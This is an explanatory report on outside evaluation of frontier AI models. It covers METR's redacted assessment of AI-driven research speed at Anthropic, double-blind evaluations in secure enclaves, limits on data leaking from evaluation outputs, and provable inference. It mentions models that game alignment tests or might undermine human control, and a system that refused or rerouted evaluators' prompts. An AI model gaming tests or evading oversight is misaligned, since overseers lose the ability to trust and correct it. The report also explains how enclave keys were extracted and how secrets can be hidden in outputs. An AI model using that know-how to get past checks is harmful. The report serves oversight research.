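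Both sides could find support in the November announcement. It lists all four claims but promises access only to "selected" models and checkpoints, and only for the first of two stages, without saying who selects them. Meinke could at least complain openly, because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its conditions and limitations in public. This right is the strongest protection in the November agreements, and Chen's reply suggests that it put some pressure on OpenAI.

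But using publicity to settle which files an evaluator may open is slow and creates ill will. The contract could have listed the training runs, checkpoints and logs that Apollo would need for each claim. If OpenAI had refused to supply some of them, Apollo would have found out before committing six people for four months, and could have dropped the claims it could not test.

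## Employee-like access at Anthropic and the dispute over publication

Apollo and OpenAI disagreed over which files Apollo could open. At Anthropic, METR saw more than it had expected, but the company then removed most of the best evidence from METR's published report.

### The October terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". The company also signed the White House accord, in which AI developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. By 15 October it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

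The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing all its safety evidence itself. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Almost everyone would want to withhold the first kind, such as a description of how to bypass a safeguard. The second kind is much broader. To assess how fast a developer's models are improving, an evaluator has to examine how the developer trains them and how much computing power it uses, so a right to delete those details could remove the core of the report.

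METR had published its own approach to risk assessment a day before Anthropic's announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the two rights this approach relies on. METR may disclose whether a developer used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the developer removed, but neither right lets METR publish any evidence.

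Amodei's pledge covered "key findings", so Anthropic could approve a conclusion for publication but delete the evidence for it, as it did in November.

### Eleven weeks of work

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and published the assessment on 5 November. If each model helps build the next, outsiders testing a model have less and less time to notice a dangerous ability before a more capable model replaces it.

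METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of that time fell before Anthropic announced the October terms, so the assessment is a better test of the rules on publication than of the new access. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and worked roughly 140 days in total, compared with the 27 days that the newspapers suing OpenAI had spent in the inspection room by November 2024. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

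*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the data included scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, which Anthropic's researchers explained. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

METR also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. Outsiders plotting progress have only public release dates, so they can't include unreleased models. With the internal dates, METR could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

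The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in AECI scores, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
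| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | – |
| METR's overall judgment of the rate of improvement | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Substantially uncertain |

Anthropic's progress sped up to an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, but the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed can lower the estimate to 1.1, or barely any acceleration. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

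METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The benchmark evidence therefore doesn't establish a doubling on its own. METR's judgment also rested on evidence the public can't see, and even with that evidence, not everyone on the team agreed.

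The overall figure applies only to well-specified tasks, where a computer or a marker can check the answer. METR was uncertain how far the figure carried over to other abilities.

The cause of the acceleration was even harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate of improvement doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

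Anthropic's staff disagreed about this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they estimated that they worked about 12 times faster on average. METR gave the polls little weight. A researcher who can program an experiment 12 times faster may still wait just as long for it to run.

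### The missing evidence

Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Brinsa reports that METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

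The redactions removed details that bear on the largest conclusions readers wanted to draw. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation fails if there is a bottleneck ahead, and Anthropic's redactions included the details about bottlenecks.

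Anthropic said the redactions targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them because the redacted details had commercial value and rivals could use them to speed up their own research.

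This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, since Amodei has called on the whole industry to slow down. It is persuasive when applied to a description of a training technique, but less so for an estimate of algorithmic progress, from which rivals would learn that Anthropic was moving quickly but not how. Even the numbers alone might show which line of research was working. Nobody outside the company can tell whether they would, but an arbitrator who had read them could.

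A training secret may lose much of its advantage within a year or two, so METR could also leave the full report with a third party, who would release it after 18 months unless Anthropic showed that a particular passage was still harmful. This would be too late for anyone to act on the finding, but readers would learn whether METR's judgment had been sound, and so how far to trust its next redacted report.

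The other measure is to have a second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, examine the same evidence and publish its own estimate. METR's team was divided, so a second team could easily arrive at a different number. The size of the difference would be informative even if neither team could explain it in public.

Neither measure would have helped with METR's planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. A developer that can do this doesn't need to redact findings, because there are none. METR did at least disclose what had happened. A contract could go further by fixing the questions at the start and requiring the developer to explain publicly why it withdrew any of them.

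### A request from Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland replied that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster (White, 2026). White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

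Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that has to scrutinise the industry.

Byrne has a point, because Anthropic's stated reason concerns what rival developers could do with the information, and a parliamentary committee isn't a rival developer. The company could reasonably worry about leaks, since a short secret is easy to repeat and each additional reader adds to the risk. A data room open to a few members and a technical adviser would reduce that risk. The adviser would matter because few politicians could judge an estimate of algorithmic progress without help.

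### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Private access helped METR most when it could compare what Anthropic told the public with what Anthropic wrote for a smaller audience. In August, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated research and gave METR a private version.

The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that, by one leading indicator, Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

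The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference is 1.5%, and METR's estimates later varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Readers of the public report would have thought Anthropic was fairly sure it had not reached a factor of two, when it was not that sure.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

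Comparing the private and public versions of a document takes very little time and requires no model weights or computing power. It can reveal the same kind of discrepancy as comparing the FDA's rejection letters with companies' press releases. An evaluator should therefore ask for the private version of anything a developer publishes about risk. Anthropic deserves some credit because it had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's review and evidently let METR publish an unflattering comparison.

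METR had also found serious faults when it had less access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February risk report, using some additional non-public material. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, a possibility METR went on to measure in its November assessment.

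METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It had not found Anthropic's evidence convincing. Such outside evidence is a useful check on a confidential evaluation, but it is available only for models that other people can use. By November, METR was judging Anthropic's progress partly from models that nobody outside the company could test.

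### What the labs asked for

On 13 October, two days before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both had endorsed editorial independence in September. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

According to these people, the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the people described two safeguards under discussion. Lab employees would observe the evaluators as they worked, and an evaluator embedded at one lab could not work at another at the same time.

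Observers are normal in data rooms, but the official who sat with the hospital groups' advisers did not work for the hospitals. OpenAI had agreed to watch the newspapers' experts only to prevent copying. An observer employed by the lab would learn what the evaluators suspected and could warn colleagues before the evaluators spoke to them. Employees would also be less candid in front of a colleague, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

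The observer would also do little to prevent the leak that worries the labs, since an evaluator would still remember the training methods. To prevent copying, an outside security firm could take the observer's place and report only breaches of the rules.

The ban on working at two labs would be more restrictive if it applied to organisations rather than individuals. METR's staff were at OpenAI on 15 and 16 August, a few days after METR began its assessment at Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise earlier in 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. If the ban applied to organisations, METR could have done neither. If it applied to individuals, METR could send different people to each lab.

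Even that would soon strain METR's staffing. Its website lists 27 technical staff, apart from its leadership, and a team of six at each of five developers would take 30. The ban on individuals nevertheless seems a reasonable condition of access, because it blocks the most direct way for secrets to pass between two competitors and still lets one organisation compare them. It protects secrets less well, though, than a clean team's cooling-off period.

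The evaluators' main objection is that the information labs want to keep secret is often the evidence evaluators need. A person familiar with earlier dealings with the labs told Reuters that what the labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. The November assessment is a clear example, because an estimate of algorithmic progress is commercially valuable and is also some of the best evidence on whether AI research is accelerating.

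In September METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, gave a more fundamental reason for publishing evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment, and worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training taught it to game the test.

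Financial auditors can publish a short opinion and keep their working papers private because accountants have agreed on the rules behind the opinion. METR's team had no such rules and had to decide which models to include, how to treat the difficulty of tasks and how much weight to give an emoji poll. Other researchers can improve on those choices only if they can see how they affected the result. The case for redaction is therefore weakest now, when developers have the most freedom to redact, and should become stronger as methods settle.

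### Who chooses the evaluators?

The labs do. Experts told Reuters that this was a concern, and some of them warned that without agreed standards and legislation the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

Anthropic says it looks for evaluators with expertise and independence. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. It is also in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

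METR meets the financial test better than most organisations could. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, with a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It does use a great many free tokens from developers, but donors could replace them if a developer withdrew them.

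METR had no substitute for the access Anthropic gave it. It acknowledged in the November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. By Anthropic's own standard, an evaluator that needs a company's invitation for its next piece of work is operationally dependent on that company. METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that this dependence had not silenced it, but an evaluator with fewer other projects might find it harder to be as frank.

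Recruitment creates a more ordinary conflict of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had an unconflicted colleague review that person's work. Labs worry that an evaluator will leave for a rival, but here the offer came from the company being evaluated. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please it. The contract could forbid the developer to recruit from the team during the assessment and for some months afterwards, which would be a small burden on the developer.

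### METR's own security

Developers also have to consider whether outsiders could steal their secrets from the evaluator. At the end of August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key and used a substantial amount of METR's credit to run publicly available models. In May, METR saw attackers systematically probing its public-facing systems. The attackers found an internal connection that METR had exposed by mistake and tried to reach internal data through it, but failed.

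METR and its security consultants believe the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. METR still treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

These incidents support the developers' case for making evaluators work on company equipment. If METR's staff read Anthropic's training records on Anthropic's computers, someone who breaks into METR won't find the records there. METR's notes and unredacted drafts would still be worth stealing, so they should stay on the developer's machines or with a third party. The incidents are not evidence for the other fear, that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival, and they don't justify control over what METR publishes.

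METR described its precautions six months before it disclosed the attacks. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only researchers working on the model may see its answers. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. Staff log their slips and near misses, and METR praises those who handle secrets carefully.

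Its list of easy mistakes includes revealing a project through the name of a calendar event on a meeting-room display. Staff can also give something away by confirming that METR does not have access to a model, because their silence about another model then becomes suspicious. Another mistake is betting on public prediction markets about subjects on which they may have inside knowledge, which is similar to what the FDA's chemist went to prison for.

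These measures are more thorough than a confidentiality agreement alone, and they are cheap enough for smaller evaluators to copy. METR has also obtained a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor assesses the design of an organisation's security controls at a single date. A developer wanting more assurance could ask for Type II certification, which tests whether the controls worked over several months.

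## Evaluation inside secure hardware

METR worked on Anthropic's own computers, so it had to trust Anthropic not to watch what it did. With a secure enclave, whose contents the machine's operator can't read, the developer could load a model and the evaluator could load test questions without either seeing what the other had loaded.

Enclaves have been on sale for years. Apple's first was in the iPhone 5S of 2013, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing data without seeing it. Older enclaves had too little memory for a large model. According to *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for keeping test questions private, enclaves on recent AI chips have enough.

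### How an enclave works

The owner of a computer can normally read everything in its memory. The owner can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back invented results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave makes both difficult.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys this key when the enclave stops.

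To show which program is running, the chip calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads, then signs the hashes. The signed statement is called an attestation. An evaluation could go like this:

1. One side rents a machine and starts an enclave with software that both have agreed on. The only special power this gives it is the ability to switch the enclave off.
2. Each side sends the enclave a random number and receives an attestation that includes it. An old attestation would not contain the new number, so nobody can pass one off as current.
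3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If any of them differs, it sends nothing.
4. The attestation contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The developer uses it to send the weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with the tests. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run, and approves or rejects it.
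6. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them.

The hashes are of little use unless somebody knows what the software does. A program could have a valid hash and still copy the evaluator's questions to a file outside the enclave. The design therefore calls for public source code that produces exactly the same file, and so the same hash, whoever compiles it. An evaluator can compile the code or ask someone it trusts to do so, and one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

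Some of the code is also secret. The developer's program for running the model may reveal the architecture, and the evaluator's scoring program may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side redact passages of its code. Software then checks that the redacted passages use only approved operations, such as adding or multiplying numbers, and none that can send data out. These passages resemble the redactions in a published drug trial report, except that the reader has some assurance about what the hidden code can do.

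### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind on a commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen the test questions to a student who has seen the exam questions in advance. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, had already faced this problem. They could reach OpenAI's o3 only through an interface that OpenAI operated, so they tested it only on "semi-private" questions, as Bucknall and colleagues note.

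Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing where Brundage works, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed the approvals and ran each job only after both sides had agreed to it.

| | What it brought | What the enclave hid from it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model's weights and the code that runs them | The prompts and the model's responses |
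| AVERI | Prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks | The weights |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Its own unreleased prompts | The weights |
| Google Cloud | A machine with one Nvidia H100 chip and an Intel processor | Everything inside the enclave |

MLCommons took its prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff judge them. Singapore's prompts were meant to elicit content that would be harmful there.

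This was an advance on a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute was then called. That trial took under two hours to run, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), but it used public biology questions and GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, so neither side had a secret to lose. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* treats the use of real secrets as the milestone. A similar system from MLCommons and Google Cloud lets developers test medical AI on hospitals' patient records without either side seeing the other's material, IT Brief New Zealand reports.

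Trask and colleagues give no scores for Gemini and don't say how many prompts the evaluators used, so readers can learn that the arrangement worked but not whether the model is safe. They all work for organisations that took part, and no outside team has yet published an attempt to break the system.

### What AVERI still had to take on trust

Google did not rewrite the code that runs Gemini to use only open-source operations, because the engineers judged this too big a job for the project. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code, and the approved list could not cover all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. As a result, some of Google's secret code handled AVERI's secret questions without the protection that the approved list was meant to provide.

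The attestation also depended on Google, which owned the model and the cloud. Google's services signed and verified the report, and outsiders could not reproduce the exact version of the operating system that ran in the enclave. The setup would still help an evaluator a lot if they trust Google Cloud but worry that their questions could end up in DeepMind's training data. An evaluator who suspects the whole company would gain much less, and should ask for another company's cloud or an independent check of the attestation.

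The evaluators saw the model's answers but not its activations, so this was a black-box evaluation with private questions. It was also small in computing terms. By contrast, a model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, would need 13 H100 chips just to hold those weights in memory. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought such methods needed large efficiency gains before they could handle frontier models. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to use clusters of many chips.

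They found that computing power was no longer the main obstacle. Legal agreements and code review took more effort, as they had in 2024. Developers and evaluators could reduce that work by agreeing on a standard contract and reusing code that has already been reviewed, much as universities sign one master agreement with Vivli that covers many requests.

### Looking inside the model

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes using enclaves for the deeper access that developers usually refuse. The weights would stay in the enclave, and the evaluator would request signals from inside the model through a standard interface. A checkpoint would control which results could leave. For example, an evaluator could ask how strongly an internal pattern associated with lying appears in each of 1,000 answers and receive one number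 per answer.

The paper calls this "de facto glass-box" access. It resembles the "de facto white-box" category that Tlaie and Farrell described, but evaluators limited to a fixed set of signals could do less than evaluators able to run any process. The paper also proposes three ways to divide trust between the parties. It describes the hardware as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

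Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has taken a step towards building one. Its design gives evaluators four tools:

- recording activations
- changing activations to see how the model's behaviour changes (steering)
- seeing which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle an input
- calculating which parts of an input affect the answer most (input gradients).

Pour Demain tried an existing tool for studying activations on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, spread over eight chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which provided the enclaves, so they have a product to promote.

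The enclave's protection made GLM-5.1 about 33% slower with the tool running, compared with about 7% without it. The chip calculates at nearly full speed inside an enclave, but data moving between the chip and the main processor must be encrypted. The tool makes the two communicate far more often, so the delays add up.

The times that McCann-Sayles and Verma give for one set of test runs show a larger cost:

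| | No enclave | Enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Running step by step, without the tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Running step by step, with the tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

An evaluator using the tool in an enclave would wait almost five times as long as an ordinary user with no enclave (2.168 ÷ 0.445 = 4.9). Most of the delay comes from running the model step by step, which the tool currently requires even outside an enclave. An evaluator running a few thousand tests could probably accept that delay, though a developer serving millions of customers couldn't.

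The experiment measured speed and used GLM-5.1, whose weights were already public. Nobody has yet shown that the interface would stop a determined evaluator from extracting a secret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist.

### How much could leak through the results?

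An enclave must release some output, and a dishonest evaluator could hide a secret in it. The simplest output control is a size limit. If each evaluation can release at most *B* bits, *n* evaluations can release at most *n* × *B* bits. A dishonest evaluator therefore needs at least *S* ÷ *B* evaluations to steal an incompressible secret of *S* bits, however it is encoded.

Take a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each, and a limit of 10 megabytes per evaluation:

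- size of the weights: 1,000,000,000,000 × 8 bits = 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte
- limit: 10 megabytes = 80 million bits
- evaluations needed: 8 trillion ÷ 80 million = 100,000.

At ten evaluations a day, the theft would take more than 27 years, or half as long for a rougher copy with 4 bits per weight. Several evaluators could pool what they took, so the developer should set a total limit for the model as well as one for each evaluation.

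The calculation covers theft of the weights but not copying of the model's abilities. Ten megabytes of plain text is around 1.7 million words. After a hundred evaluations, a dishonest evaluator would have around 170 million words of a frontier model's answers, which a competitor could use to distill the model. Developers would therefore need a separate limit on long text answers.

A size limit does almost nothing to protect a short secret. Suppose a competitor has narrowed a model's architecture down to 1,000 equally likely designs, so its chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 1,000. A message of *B* bits can multiply that chance by up to 2 to the power of *B*. Ten bits, barely more than one letter of text, are enough to identify the design with certainty, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. A line such as "96 layers, 512 experts, 8 active" would fit into the 10-megabyte limit hundreds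 of thousands of times.

Activations can also accidentally disclose part of the architecture, because the number of values shows how wide the layer is. Releasing a number calculated from the activations would be safer. Suppose a layer produces 16,000 values of two bytes each for every word fragment. One full set takes 32 kilobytes, so about 300 sets would use up the limit. A two-byte lie-detection score is 16,000 times smaller and doesn't reveal the layer's width. Goyal and colleagues got most of the benefit for lie detection from a single layer, and an evaluator could train a similar probe inside the enclave and release only its scores.

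Someone still has to check that a column of scores contains scores. In a competition case, an official reads the advisers' notes before they leave the data room. In the Gemini pilot, Google could not read the responses, and didn't need to, since any customer can obtain responses from the model. With activations, the two sides' interests conflict, because a developer that reads the results can check whether they reveal its architecture but may also learn what the evaluator is testing.

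Software in the enclave could check routine results by accepting only numbers within a set range and rounding them. A score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, has about 100 possible values and so carries fewer than seven bits of information. A thousand such scores could still encode a hidden sentence, so the evaluator's code also needs reviewing. Some results, such as a written explanation of a strange behaviour, don't fit a standard form. A third party bound to secrecy could read these for both sides.

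### Searching training data without reading it

OpenMined has also worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, to test a way to search training data. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, the evaluator wanted to know whether a dataset it couldn't read contained information about certain biological agents. As in the FDA's Sentinel system, the evaluator sent its question to the data. For safety, the team used a soil bacterium and two common viruses as stand-ins for more dangerous agents.

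EleutherAI held over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied a private collection with many documents about the three agents. The evaluator first wrote and tested a search program on mock data that had the same structure but invented contents. EleutherAI reviewed and approved the program, then ran it on the real documents. Its staff examined the matches and released only a summary.

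The program used a standard method that gives more weight to words rare in the rest of the collection. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returns.

| Search term | Share of documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (the bacterium) | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
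| "influenza" | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search worked fairly well for "subtilis", probably because people write the name in few ways. For "RSV", only about one in nine returned documents was relevant, and the search missed two in five relevant documents. EleutherAI reports that many of the missed documents were about products and reagents. The demonstration was meant to test the procedure, and a search that took account of meaning would probably have done better.

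Because the search missed some documents, an evaluator who checks a developer's filter this way could wrongly report that a dataset is clean. If three dangerous papers remain in the dataset and the search has a 57% chance of finding each one, the chance that it misses all three is about 8% (0.43 × 0.43 × 0.43).

The team could calculate recall only because it knew which documents were relevant, and nobody would have that list for a developer's real data. OpenMined concludes that evaluators must measure how well a search performs before they run it remotely. They could also ask an independent host to mix 100 known papers into a copy of the dataset. If the search found only 57 of them, finding no other relevant papers would be weak evidence that the filter had worked. OpenMined also suggests releasing a few matching documents, which would help the evaluator see what kinds of text the search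 was matching by mistake.

The evaluator had to trust EleutherAI to run the right program on the right data, a problem that OpenMined leaves for future work. An enclave could attest to the program. It could also hash the dataset and compare the result with a hash the developer published when training began. This would prevent the developer from deleting embarrassing documents later.

That still would not prove that the developer trained the model on those documents. To prove it, the hardware would have to record the data during the training run, across thousands of chips and over weeks or months. Brundage and colleagues list this kind of proof as a research priority. For now, an evaluator who doubts the developer's word about its data needs other evidence, such as the training staff's records.

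### Is the tested model the one on sale?

A developer could have an evaluator test a cautious version of a model and then sell a more useful, less cautious one. Bucknall and colleagues point out that commercial success and good test results can conflict, which gives developers a reason to swap versions.

Honest developers can also leave evaluators unsure which model they are testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts and passed others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, this happened with every prompt. Anthropic had introduced the switching as a safeguard, but professional testers couldn't easily tell which model had answered them.

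In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can show which model produced an answer. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights, and attaches a proof to each answer. This lets anyone check that the committed weights produced the answer, without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the proof as a zkSNARK, which is a short proof that a calculation was done correctly and can keep some of the inputs secret. Unlike an attestation, the proof doesn't depend on trusting a chip's manufacturer.

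Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each word fragment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

| | |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment, once per model | 39 minutes |
| Speed of proving, on one H100 chip | About 110 tokens (word fragments) per second |
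| Size of the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Computing time, compared with simply running the model | 72 to 94 times as much |

The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds.

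Proving every answer would still take far too much computing for a popular product, but evaluators need only a random sample. If the developer had to prove one answer in 1,000, the extra computing would be roughly 7% to 9%. If it secretly used a different model for 1% of answers, an evaluator who checked 300 random answers would catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The developer must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove, or it could use the right model for those alone.

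An enclave and FlashProve would work well together. With FlashProve alone, the developer sees the questions. An enclave could hide them from the developer and confirm during the evaluation that the weights matched the published commitment. FlashProve could then be used for the later checks on the public product.

Matching weights don't guarantee matching behaviour, however. A developer can change the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, or add or remove filters, without altering the weights. An evaluation that depended on a filter would need a way to confirm that the filter was still in place.

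Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress". Pogorelec reports that the team won't promise that its paper, its formally checked protocol and the running code agree. People still have to compare them by hand. The tool is good enough for a trial between an evaluator and a willing developer, but a regulator should wait for more outside scrutiny before relying on it.

### Attacks on enclaves

An enclave is only as secure as the chip it runs on. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including, in some cases, the keys used for attestation. Someone with the attestation keys could falsely certify that an enclave was running approved software.

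The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the risk depends on who hosts it. If the developer hosts the enclave and breaks into it, the developer gains only the test questions, since it already has the weights. If the evaluator hosts it, a successful attacker gets the weights. Losing the weights is usually far worse, which is a good reason to keep the machine with the developer or a third party and let the evaluator inspect and seal it.

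Even without such attacks, both sides have to trust the manufacturer. The lowest layers of software on the chip are secret, so neither side can rebuild and check them. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are identical for every user, which makes it hard to plant a fault aimed at one victim. They also argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to cooperate to steal from an enclave, though TEE.fail suggests that someone with physical access might be able to do it alone.

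How much this matters depends on what the enclave holds. Leaked test questions about hate speech would be annoying and expensive to replace. The weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon might attract a foreign intelligence service, which could afford much more than a $1,000 device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that it is unclear how well current enclaves withstand attack and that the world may need new AI chips.

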